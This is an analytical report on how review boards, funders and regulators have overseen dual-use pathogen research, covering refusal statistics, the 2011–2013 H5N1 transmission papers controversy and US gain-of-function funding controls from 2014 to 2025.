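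The institutional review entity (IRE) has at least five members, and anyone involved in the project cannot take part in the decision. The members first review the principal investigator's assessment of whether the project is expected to produce any of the seven effects listed in US policy. If they expect at least one, they decide whether the project meets the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Only a project that meets both criteria needs a risk mitigation plan.

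If the IRE classifies the project as DURC, the university must tell the funding agency within 30 days and draft a risk-mitigation plan within 90. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a plan can change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, or require tests of whether medical treatments work against the agent. The plan must also cover how the researcher will communicate the results. The IRE rechecks it regularly while the work continues.

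At NIH, the scientists who judge a proposal's quality also look for biological hazards, and they can recommend that NIH refuse a project that might endanger the public. If they favour funding a proposal, NIH staff go through a safety checklist. If the work involves a pathogen that might cause a pandemic, a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decides whether the proposal needs P3CO review by the health department. If it does, the applicant can go ahead with that review, remove or modify the worrying part, or submit a different proposal.

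NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund the project without the university committee's approval, so the committee can stop it by withholding approval. NIH can also reject the project later. But outright refusal is seldom necessary, because agency officials say their own committees withhold approval until the researcher has resolved every concern. A project sent back several times can still count as an approval, even if the committee would never have accepted the first version. If the researcher gives up partway through, there may be no refusal to record.

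### What the health agencies have counted

NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. Most projects last several years, so adding the annual figures would count them more than once.

This number is a poor denominator for a refusal rate because it covers only work that NIH supported, not proposals that NIH turned down or that a university committee stopped earlier. It also does not show how many of the 200 to 300 met the definition of DURC. Many projects on dangerous microbes have aims, such as a better diagnostic test, that would produce none of the seven effects.

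FDA officials told GAO that the agency had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of the risks. GAO does not report how many projects the FDA reviewed, so the absence of refusals cannot be used to set an upper limit on the refusal rate. The FDA also said that, as of December 2024, it had not funded any DURC or any research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, so it may have had little reason to refuse anything.

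The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which pays for vaccines and drugs for use in emergencies, instead refuses to fund any proposal that its panel finds to involve gain-of-function research. Researchers who know this rule have no reason to submit such proposals, so even a very effective rule could produce few refusals.

Agencies have better numbers that the public cannot see. The 2012 policy requires agencies to report regularly to the White House on how many projects used the 15 agents, how many might produce one of the seven effects, and how many were DURC. They must also summarise the risks and the measures taken to reduce them. The health department's agencies sent such a report in December 2024. FDA officials said they did not publish the information because nobody required them to.

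GAO recommended publishing the outcomes of risk reviews, with suitable protection for sensitive details. Officials at two of the agencies supported releasing general information and suggested including the number of projects denied funding or approval because of risk. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation but promised more transparency once a new policy was in place.

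### Restricted experiments

Much better figures exist for the few experiments that legally require permission. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the US health and agriculture departments, controls the possession of dozens of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. It must approve certain "restricted experiments" before anyone conducts them or possesses their products, regardless of who funds the work.

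All the requests below are for one of two kinds of restricted experiment. The first would give a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors, vets or farmers need to control it. The second involves the genes for extremely potent toxins, in practice botulinum toxin. Both resemble experiments that NIH barred in 1976. A third kind, restricted more recently, involves certain hybrids of SARS viruses.

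A committee of officials from several departments, including health, defence and agriculture, advises on each request. When a request involves drug resistance, the committee considers whether doctors in the United States or abroad use the drug to treat the disease, and whether other drugs would work. The program director responsible for that agent then decides.

| Annual report | New requests | Approved | Denied | Undecided at year's end | Enquiries that needed no approval |
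|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 report | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 2016 report | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| 2017 report | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2018 report | 1 | 2 (one from 2017) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 report | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 report | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Not given |

These seven reports record 20 decisions, of which 12 (60%) were denials. They list 22 requests, but the two left undecided in 2016 may be counted again among the seven in 2017, which would reduce the total to 20 requests without changing the number of decisions. A full count for the decade would also need the figures for 2019, 2021 and 2022.

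The Federal Select Agent Program denied all nine of the drug-resistance requests it decided, but approved eight of the 11 toxin requests. One of the three toxin denials was for a procedural reason. The program said the applicant wanted blanket approval for a series of experiments without giving details of each.

Nine denials out of nine requests is still a small sample, and the requests were not independent. Three came from one academic institution in 2016, and the other six, also academic, were decided in 2017. A few laboratories may therefore account for most of the denials. Even so, these denials are among the clearest cases in the American records of review stopping proposed work. The decisions were also stricter than NIH's own on drug resistance, though NIH's cases mostly involved less dangerous bacteria.

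Even with a 60% refusal rate for restricted experiments, the rate for all research on dangerous pathogens could be very low. Seven years of reports include twelve denials, or fewer than two a year. That would be less than 1% of the 200 to 300 projects that NIH supports annually. The comparison is rough because the select agent list is much longer than the list of 15 and NIH does not fund all the work.

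The reviewers here were government officials with legal power, judging other people's projects. Their denials are therefore weak evidence of how often a university committee would refuse its own colleagues.

### Boards outside the United States

In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, published joint recommendations on research that others could misuse. The two organizations set up a joint committee and encouraged universities and institutes to form local ethics committees, and more than a hundred did so. These local committees can consider research in any discipline and are not limited to a list of agents, but they mostly give advice and rely on researchers to bring them cases. Germany's national ethics council had wanted a commission established by law, but did not get one.

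The World Health Organization (WHO) has far more control over research on live smallpox virus, because only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it. An advisory committee created in 1999 reviews the research they propose. WHO's rules also forbid anyone to put smallpox genes into related viruses, and limit how much of the virus's DNA other laboratories may have. The committee's power comes from the scarcity of the virus, so it does not extend to work on close relatives such as horsepox, which researchers synthesised without needing the committee's permission.

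iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, reviews projects that are still being designed. Teams describe their plans on safety forms and need permission to use organisms or genetic parts outside an approved list. The organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. Students who want to compete have every reason to change a project early, and they lose much less by doing so than a scientist with a five-year grant.

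Refusal counts from these bodies would not be directly comparable with American counts. A local German committee that reviews only the cases researchers find troubling would likely advise against a larger share of them than iGEM, which screens every team. The German committees are probably the more informative comparison for American universities because, like American ones, they judge the work of colleagues.

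### Why boards refuse so little

The select agent figures are the best evidence that researchers avoid proposing what a board would refuse. The program received 11 drug-resistance requests in 2016 and 2017, or nine if the 2017 figure includes the two held over, and approved none of those it decided. The reports for 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024 list no such requests. The number of registered institutions fell by only about a fifth, from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024. Researchers seem to have learned that such requests would be refused and stopped making them, but a few laboratories losing interest could produce the same pattern, so the evidence is only suggestive.

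There is stronger evidence that review quietly changes projects. Committees keep sending a project back until they are satisfied, which almost guarantees changes. In the P3CO reviews, where outcomes are public, three of the four projects that NIH had referred by July 2025 went forward only after modification, and the fourth received no funding. Four exceptionally worrying projects are too few and too unusual to show how often an ordinary IRE changes an experiment. Researchers may soon be able to find out by counting the changes recorded in a few hundred sets of biosafety committee minutes, which NIH has required institutions to post since June 2025. Many universities use the same committee, or part of it, as their IRE.

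The list of 15 agents omitted mousepox and SARS, for example, so some hazardous work never reached the boards. This helps explain why the boards refused few projects, but not why they refused a small share of the projects they reviewed. Limiting review to especially dangerous agents should raise the share worth refusing. The rate is low partly because the list also covers a lot of harmless work on those agents. A list of worrying results, like Fink's, would select projects better, but it would depend more on researchers predicting their results correctly.

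Reviewers may have conflicts of interest. An IRE's members usually work for the institution that will receive the grant, and the 2014 policy excluded only people involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it. At the FDA, the managers who approve the agency's own pathogen research also consider how much it would help the agency's mission, which is sensible but gives them a reason to approve it. GAO has criteria for judging whether oversight is independent and expert, but did not apply them in its 2026 review. Nobody appears to have tested for bias by giving the same proposals to an IRE and to a panel of outsiders and comparing their decisions.

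The select agent reports are fairly encouraging about researchers' expertise and less so about that of boards. Six of the reports mention 77 enquiries about experiments that turned out not to need approval, and 20 requests about experiments that did. Scientists who work with these agents evidently ask when they are unsure, at least where the definition is specific and legally binding. In the surveys, by contrast, few life scientists recognised dual-use problems in their own work, though the respondents had much less reason to know the rules.

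A university board gets little practice. Roughly 83 of the 230 institutions registered in 2024, or about 36%, were academic. If NIH's 200 to 300 projects were spread evenly among them, each would have about three at a time, and most of those would probably not be DURC. Board members could serve for years without seeing a project that ought to be stopped. A central panel would see more cases and learn from them, which is one advantage the select agent committee has over any single university.

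## The bird flu transmission papers, 2011–2013

By 2011 about 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu had died. The virus rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but virologists worried that it might evolve to do so. Two groups set out to learn whether it could, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads in people.

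Most of the review for possible misuse began only after the researchers had written their papers, although the Fink report had recommended review before experiments began.

### How the experiments were approved

The US government had asked for this research. A panel that NIH convened in 2006 to set priorities for bird flu research recommended experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people. NIH then funded several such projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel paid close attention to biosafety, but dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

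The universities did somewhat more. A timeline presented at a meeting of COGR (2012), an association of American research universities, shows that Wisconsin reviewed Kawaoka's project for both biosafety and dual use. The Rotterdam laboratory raised its containment level for the work and had to satisfy Dutch and American rules.

Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the code, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier used the code when starting the project and was convinced the work complied. He did not think this was a scandal, because the code was meant to make scientists think and did not say which experiments were acceptable. But the case suggests that awareness of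 dual-use problems, which many biologists lacked, is not enough to make a researcher hold back.

No federal policy required anyone else to check. The NSABB had proposed an oversight system in 2007 and, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. The experiments fell into at least two of Fink's seven classes. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the dual-use policy of March 2012 would have covered them if it had existed when the groups applied for funding. The policy would have required a review but not necessarily a refusal.

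### The advice to publish without methods

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". The talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The journals and their referees recognised that others might misuse the work, and the US government asked the NSABB for advice.

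On 12 October eight members of the board began to receive the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined in. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would still get the full papers.

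The board had never recommended restricting a paper. Its members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. But they judged the potential harm from publishing the details to be unusually large, and voted unanimously to recommend withholding them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uncomfortable with redaction but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

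In December, the government passed the advice to the authors and editors as a nonbinding request. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle, on condition that the government find a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

### The 60-day moratorium

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some H5N1 research. They would not try to make H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

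The moratorium covered experiments, whereas the NSABB had mainly worried about publication. Board members had discussed a moratorium on communicating such results, but the researchers' letter did not mention postponing the two papers. Pausing the experiments reduced the risk of an accident while the pause lasted, but not the risk that somebody would misuse existing results.

According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers of the pause worried governments might stop the research themselves. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The flu researchers wrote of a "perceived fear" of an accidental release and assured the public that their laboratories were safe, whereas the signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had admitted that they did not know how large the risk was.

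Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, identified only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the one over recombinant DNA. The bird flu pause was voluntary, but NIH and other American agencies said they would abide by it in the research they conducted or funded, so scientists who depended on their grants had little choice.

### Why redaction failed

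The World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to decide what to do about the papers and the viruses. Most were flu researchers, and Fouchier and Kawaoka both presented their work. Participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was impractical. They preferred full publication after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. They also asked for the moratorium to continue until the authorities had set conditions for further experiments.

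Redacting the papers would have required somebody to decide who could see the details, deliver them securely to laboratories in many countries and keep them confidential afterwards. No organisation had the authority or the means to do this, and the participants did not think anyone could create a system quickly. They also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

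Besides, the results had already begun to spread. Fouchier had described his in Malta. According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the research, said that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. He thought that restricting them at that stage would achieve little and that stricter rules for the laboratories were more urgent.

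NIH director Francis Collins told the NSABB in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Withholding the details could also damage a 2011 international agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive benefits from the research in return. The two groups had obtained their H5N1 viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. Officials in affected countries such as Indonesia might reasonably ask why they should supply viruses to foreign laboratories that kept the results from them.

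Casadevall, Enquist and four other scientists who had served on the NSABB wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) that officials had told the board the bird flu papers must be published in full or not at all. They thought the botulinum papers of 2013 showed that redaction could work. But the botulinum researchers had raised the concern about publication themselves, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had not wanted to withhold anything.

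### The board changes its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to contain information that someone could soon use to do harm, because neither virus appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New, unpublished evidence about H5N1 in the wild suggested that the papers' details might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

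The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought Fouchier's virus spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as its parent strain, and that his paper could therefore directly help an attacker. They could accept Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and looking for the changes seen in the laboratory could distract health officials from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

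David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data to reassure him that the virus was any less virulent. He also complained that he had too little time to assess some of what the authors presented. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said even the 12 members who voted for publication were uneasy about this uncertainty.

Michael Osterholm, another dissenter, made a more serious complaint in a leaked letter to NIH. He wrote that NIH officials had planned an agenda "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. He said that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from frontline bird flu control had spoken. Fouchier had also mentioned a result that was not in his paper, and Osterholm expected it to raise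 the same problems. CIDRAP News, which belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directs, described the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

NIH official Amy Patterson rejected the charge, saying that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week beforehand and had not commented on it, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance and control at the meeting.

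The review still had a conflict of interest, even if nobody rigged the agenda. NIH had paid for both studies, ran the board, and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had sponsored the studies, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

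The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board came to see the details as harmless. New information probably changed some members' minds, especially about Kawaoka's paper. But Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred publication with controlled access to some data. Once officials had ruled that out, members who preferred redaction had to choose between full publication and none.

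### The Dutch export licence

In April the US government accepted the board's new advice, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May. Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block publication but had no law written for that purpose, so they used European Union export rules. These rules are meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they cover technical data on certain dangerous viruses. Sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export.

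Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest, received the licence on 27 April 2012 and published in *Science* in June.

Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the rules exempted basic research and information that was already public. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court reasoned that making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal", which went beyond basic research, and that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. Fouchier replied that under this interpretation, hundreds of papers a year across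 the European Union would need permits.

An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 on procedural grounds. Erasmus already had its licence, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, wrote that the legal basis was still unclear, although he said elsewhere that most people assumed the requirement still applied. The Dutch government considered itself vindicated by the proceedings.

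Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government could have refused the licence and prosecuted Fouchier if he published anyway, but it let the paper appear.

### The end of the moratorium

The moratorium was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. By October 2012 its leaders had lost patience. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide on its safety requirements. A Dutch commission had found Fouchier's existing safety measures adequate, whereas Canada had decided to require the highest level of containment and the United States was still deciding.

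On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that researchers with approval from their governments and institutions had a "public-health responsibility" to resume. The group told other scientists not to restart in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, or with US funding in any country. Fouchier expected to resume within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka had to wait.

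The US health department issued its conditions in February. It would review proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals and fund only those that met seven requirements, including that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. In mid-2013 ASIS International (2013), an association of security professionals, reported that American experiments still had to go through this extra review. Kawaoka's group was therefore delayed by well over a year.

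This line of research resumed. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* notes that papers on similar flu experiments appeared after the moratorium. The US funding pause of 2014 interrupted some work of this kind, but a University of Wisconsin–Madison page about a minor equipment failure, *Dec. 9, 2019*, mentions an H5N1 transmission experiment in ferrets under way that day.

Review therefore *delayed* the experiments, by about a year for some groups and longer for those with American funding. The NSABB stopped neither paper, but review *delayed* both. They appeared about five and seven months after the board's first advice, though the journals would have needed some of that time anyway. Review *redirected* the papers only slightly. Both teams revised them to explain the benefits and safety measures more clearly but kept the methods in.

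### What each side thinks it gained or lost

The flu researchers thought they had lost a year of work that could help the world prepare for a pandemic, while H5N1 continued to evolve in nature. Wendy Barclay, who signed both letters, told the Science Media Centre that the two papers had been "hugely informative" about H5N1 and how other kinds of flu might jump between species. Fouchier saw some value in the dispute because it had opened a wider discussion of dual-use research.

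Critics thought the researchers had wasted the year of the moratorium. In CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Ebright called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible". Nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and he said the WHO and NIH had not held the broad discussion they had promised. In an editorial, *Nature* agreed that there was still no independent assessment, but credited the moratorium with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety measures.

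This criticism is persuasive because the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when the moratorium would end. Governments could still impose their own conditions, and several did, but they mostly judged how to do the work safely, and the question of whether anyone should do it remained open. Ehrlich, a retired judge who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

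The debate had also focused on deliberate misuse. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the NSABB at first treated accidents as secondary. In 2013, a University of Wisconsin laboratory had two accidents with modified H5N1 viruses, a spill and a needle prick. The Intercept (2022) found in NIH records that the university planned to quarantine exposed researchers at home, and that NIH threatened to end the laboratory's grant unless the university changed the plan.

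Osterholm supported the research and trusted both teams to do it safely, but he worried that less careful laboratories might copy it. He also doubted that the published details would change how affected countries monitored poultry. That doubt is compatible with Barclay's view that flu scientists learned a great deal from the details. Settling whether publication was worth the risk would require evidence that the details improved surveillance or vaccines in ways the redacted papers could not have.

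## US funding controls on gain-of-function research, 2014–2026

The NSABB could advise scientists and journals about the bird flu papers, but it had no power to stop an experiment. In 2014 the US government began using its position as the main funder of gain-of-function research to control it. A funding agency can withhold money before the work begins, without having to persuade the scientist.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

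In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had killed. The incident involved up to 75 CDC scientists, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The next month, researchers at the FDA found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes both lapses as unrelated to the bird flu experiments. But the CDC helps write the national manual on laboratory safety, so the anthrax accident made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted with a more dangerous virus.

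On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a funding pause. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) lists influenza, SARS and MERS, a coronavirus from camels that kills about 35% of the people known to have caught it. Agencies would give no new money to projects reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. An agency head could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

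The pause was only partly mandatory. The U.S. government (2014) explained in November that it had stopped the relevant work under contracts, but that researchers with existing grants could choose whether to pause. It exempted computer modelling and experiments that produced no infectious virus. NIH kept accepting applications for the restricted research and told reviewers not to mark them down for proposing it.

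NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The final figure was 21, according to GAO and Francis Collins, then NIH's director. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Collins said NIH had eventually funded 10 of the 21 through exemptions. Those 10 concerned flu or MERS. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Collins as calling the other 11 "probably obsolete".

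The pause therefore delayed at least 10 projects. Two more resumed in 2019, after a further review. What happened to the other nine is unclear, because NIH had offered to help researchers move their funding to experiments outside the pause, and some may have returned later with new proposals. The pause probably stopped a few experiments by lasting so long. The government had planned to decide on a permanent policy in 12 months, but took 38.

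During that time the NSABB commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. It recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review such projects before any agency funded them. It also asked the government to consider how to oversee work that American companies funded themselves.

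### How P3CO review worked

The health department adopted much of this advice in its framework for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review, issued on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

A proposal first had to pass NIH's ordinary scientific review. If NIH wanted to fund it, staff then asked whether they could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen made more transmissible or virulent that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Viruses found in nature didn't count, however dangerous. The framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

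NIH referred any proposal that met the definition to a group of officials from across the health department. The group examined the researcher's analysis of risks and benefits, and the plan for reducing the risks, against eight criteria:

- an independent expert review had found the research scientifically sound
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic
- the potential benefits to society justified the risks
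- no safer method could answer the same question equally well
- the researcher and institution could do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents
- the researcher would communicate the results responsibly
- the type of funding allowed continuing oversight
- the research was ethically justifiable

The group then made a nonbinding recommendation to NIH, which decided whether to fund the work and on what terms. NIH reported its decision to the group and the White House science office.

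The fourth criterion, on safer methods, drew the sharpest criticism. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter limits, pointed out in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that a researcher could always satisfy it by choosing a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. Lipsitch thought the answer was of little use because every strain in nature is different. His objection is a good one, since the criterion had reviewers assess the method but not the question. Reviewers could in principle have rejected a useless question under the third criterion, but it gave them no rule for weighing benefits against risks.

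Tom Inglesby, director of a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the new review but would have liked to see it working before the pause ended. Scientists who did the research were mostly relieved. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu studies, said his group would propose experiments it could not do during the pause.

### Four cases in seven years

The group reviewed only four projects before the government replaced the framework. All four came from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The health department's preparedness agency (ASPR) lists them in *Research Reviews*.

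| Referred | Subject | Decision on the enhanced-pathogen work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Accepted with changes | Delayed from 2014, then funded in 2019 |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu among mammals | Accepted with changes | Delayed from 2014, then funded in 2019 |
| 2019 | A network of flu research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Enhanced-pathogen part stopped, the rest funded |
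| 2024 | Not public | Not acceptable as proposed | Stopped |

NIH had funded the first two projects in 2013. During the pause, their researchers spent the money on other work. In 2019, NIAID released funds for the restricted experiments under new conditions, such as extra reporting.

In January 2026, GAO counted three projects as modified and one as unfunded. This is consistent with this list because GAO counted whole projects, and three of the four received some money. One of those three, the 2019 proposal, was funded only because its researchers had removed the part under review, so the enhanced-pathogen work itself went ahead in two of the four projects.

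ASPR and GAO disagree about who refused the 2019 work. ASPR reports that the review group found it unacceptable as proposed. GAO wrote in 2023 that the group had found it acceptable with more safeguards, and that NIH funded the proposal after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. Both accounts could be true if the group objected to the original version but would have accepted a safer one. In that case, NIH was stricter than its reviewers. By both accounts, the health department did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work.

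A refusal rate of 50% sounds high, but four cases reveal very little about how the group would have treated a larger number. Let *p* be the chance that it refuses any given project, and treat the four decisions as independent. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which two or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time:

6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025

The solution is about 0.07. Because two is half of four, the upper end is 1 minus 0.07, or about 0.93. The true refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 7% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater, because two of the four cases were similar bird flu projects that the group considered in the same year.

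### Proposals that never reached the reviewers

The review group could review only the proposals that a funding agency referred to it. If NIAID had failed to refer 16 similar proposals and funded them all, the refusal rate would have been two in 20, or 10%. Nobody knows how many such proposals went unreferred, if any.

GAO raised concerns in 2023 that the framework never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean that research was more likely than not to produce an enhanced pathogen, and others that it was certain to. Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials thought it was clear enough, although NIAID's own guidance told staff to refer a proposal if in doubt.

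GAO also criticised the group's secrecy. The health department did not disclose the members' qualifications or how they applied the criteria, so GAO could not judge whether they had the right expertise. Officials said some staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. Such threats are a serious reason to withhold members' names, but not their professions. GAO's recommendations on the definition and on transparency were still open in December 2025.

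The most disputed project that did not go through P3CO review was an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials told GAO that the P3CO framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people and because the experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to humans.

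During the funding pause, NIH staff asked an internal committee to decide whether some of EcoHealth's proposed experiments counted as gain-of-function research. The committee let them proceed, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research. As a condition of the grant, NIH also required the researchers to stop if an altered virus grew much better than the original. It later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners, and ended that part of the award.

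A condition like this makes sense when nobody can predict an experiment's result, but it works only if the funder learns the result promptly. That is harder when the grant holder's partner laboratory in another country does the experiment.

The grant matters to later politics because some people believe that research of this kind caused the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the literature that GAO reviewed for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from such research, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed could not name one either. The eighth thought the evidence showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 had a research origin. The grant also shows how much depended on a funder's judgement that a project fell outside the rules.

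Because of the exclusion for natural viruses, P3CO review also did not cover projects that searched for viruses without enhancing them. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development started one such project, DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find unknown viruses in wildlife and identify those most likely to infect people. Critics feared that field workers would catch one, or that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would help somebody start a pandemic deliberately. The agency ended the programme in 2023, but P3CO review played no part in the decision. Ending it did not prevent scientists with other funding from searching for viruses.

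Officials sometimes learned of a gap in oversight only because a researcher's institution told them, as in April 2021, when one voluntarily informed the CDC about planned research that could have made the COVID-19 virus more dangerous. That November the government brought certain hybrids of SARS viruses under the select agent rules. The CDC did not list the COVID-19 virus itself, because the rules would have slowed testing and drug development during the pandemic. In 2022 Boston University scientists posted a study of a different hybrid, which the new rule did not cover.

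### The suspensions of 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy to replace P3CO review and the separate rules on dual-use research. Universities prepared for it, but on 5 May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a stricter policy. The order prohibited federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, including China, and suspended funding for such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

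NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, put the order into effect. NIH gave researchers until 30 June to check their own projects and refused to consider exceptions. In 2014, by contrast, it had exempted nearly half of the affected projects.

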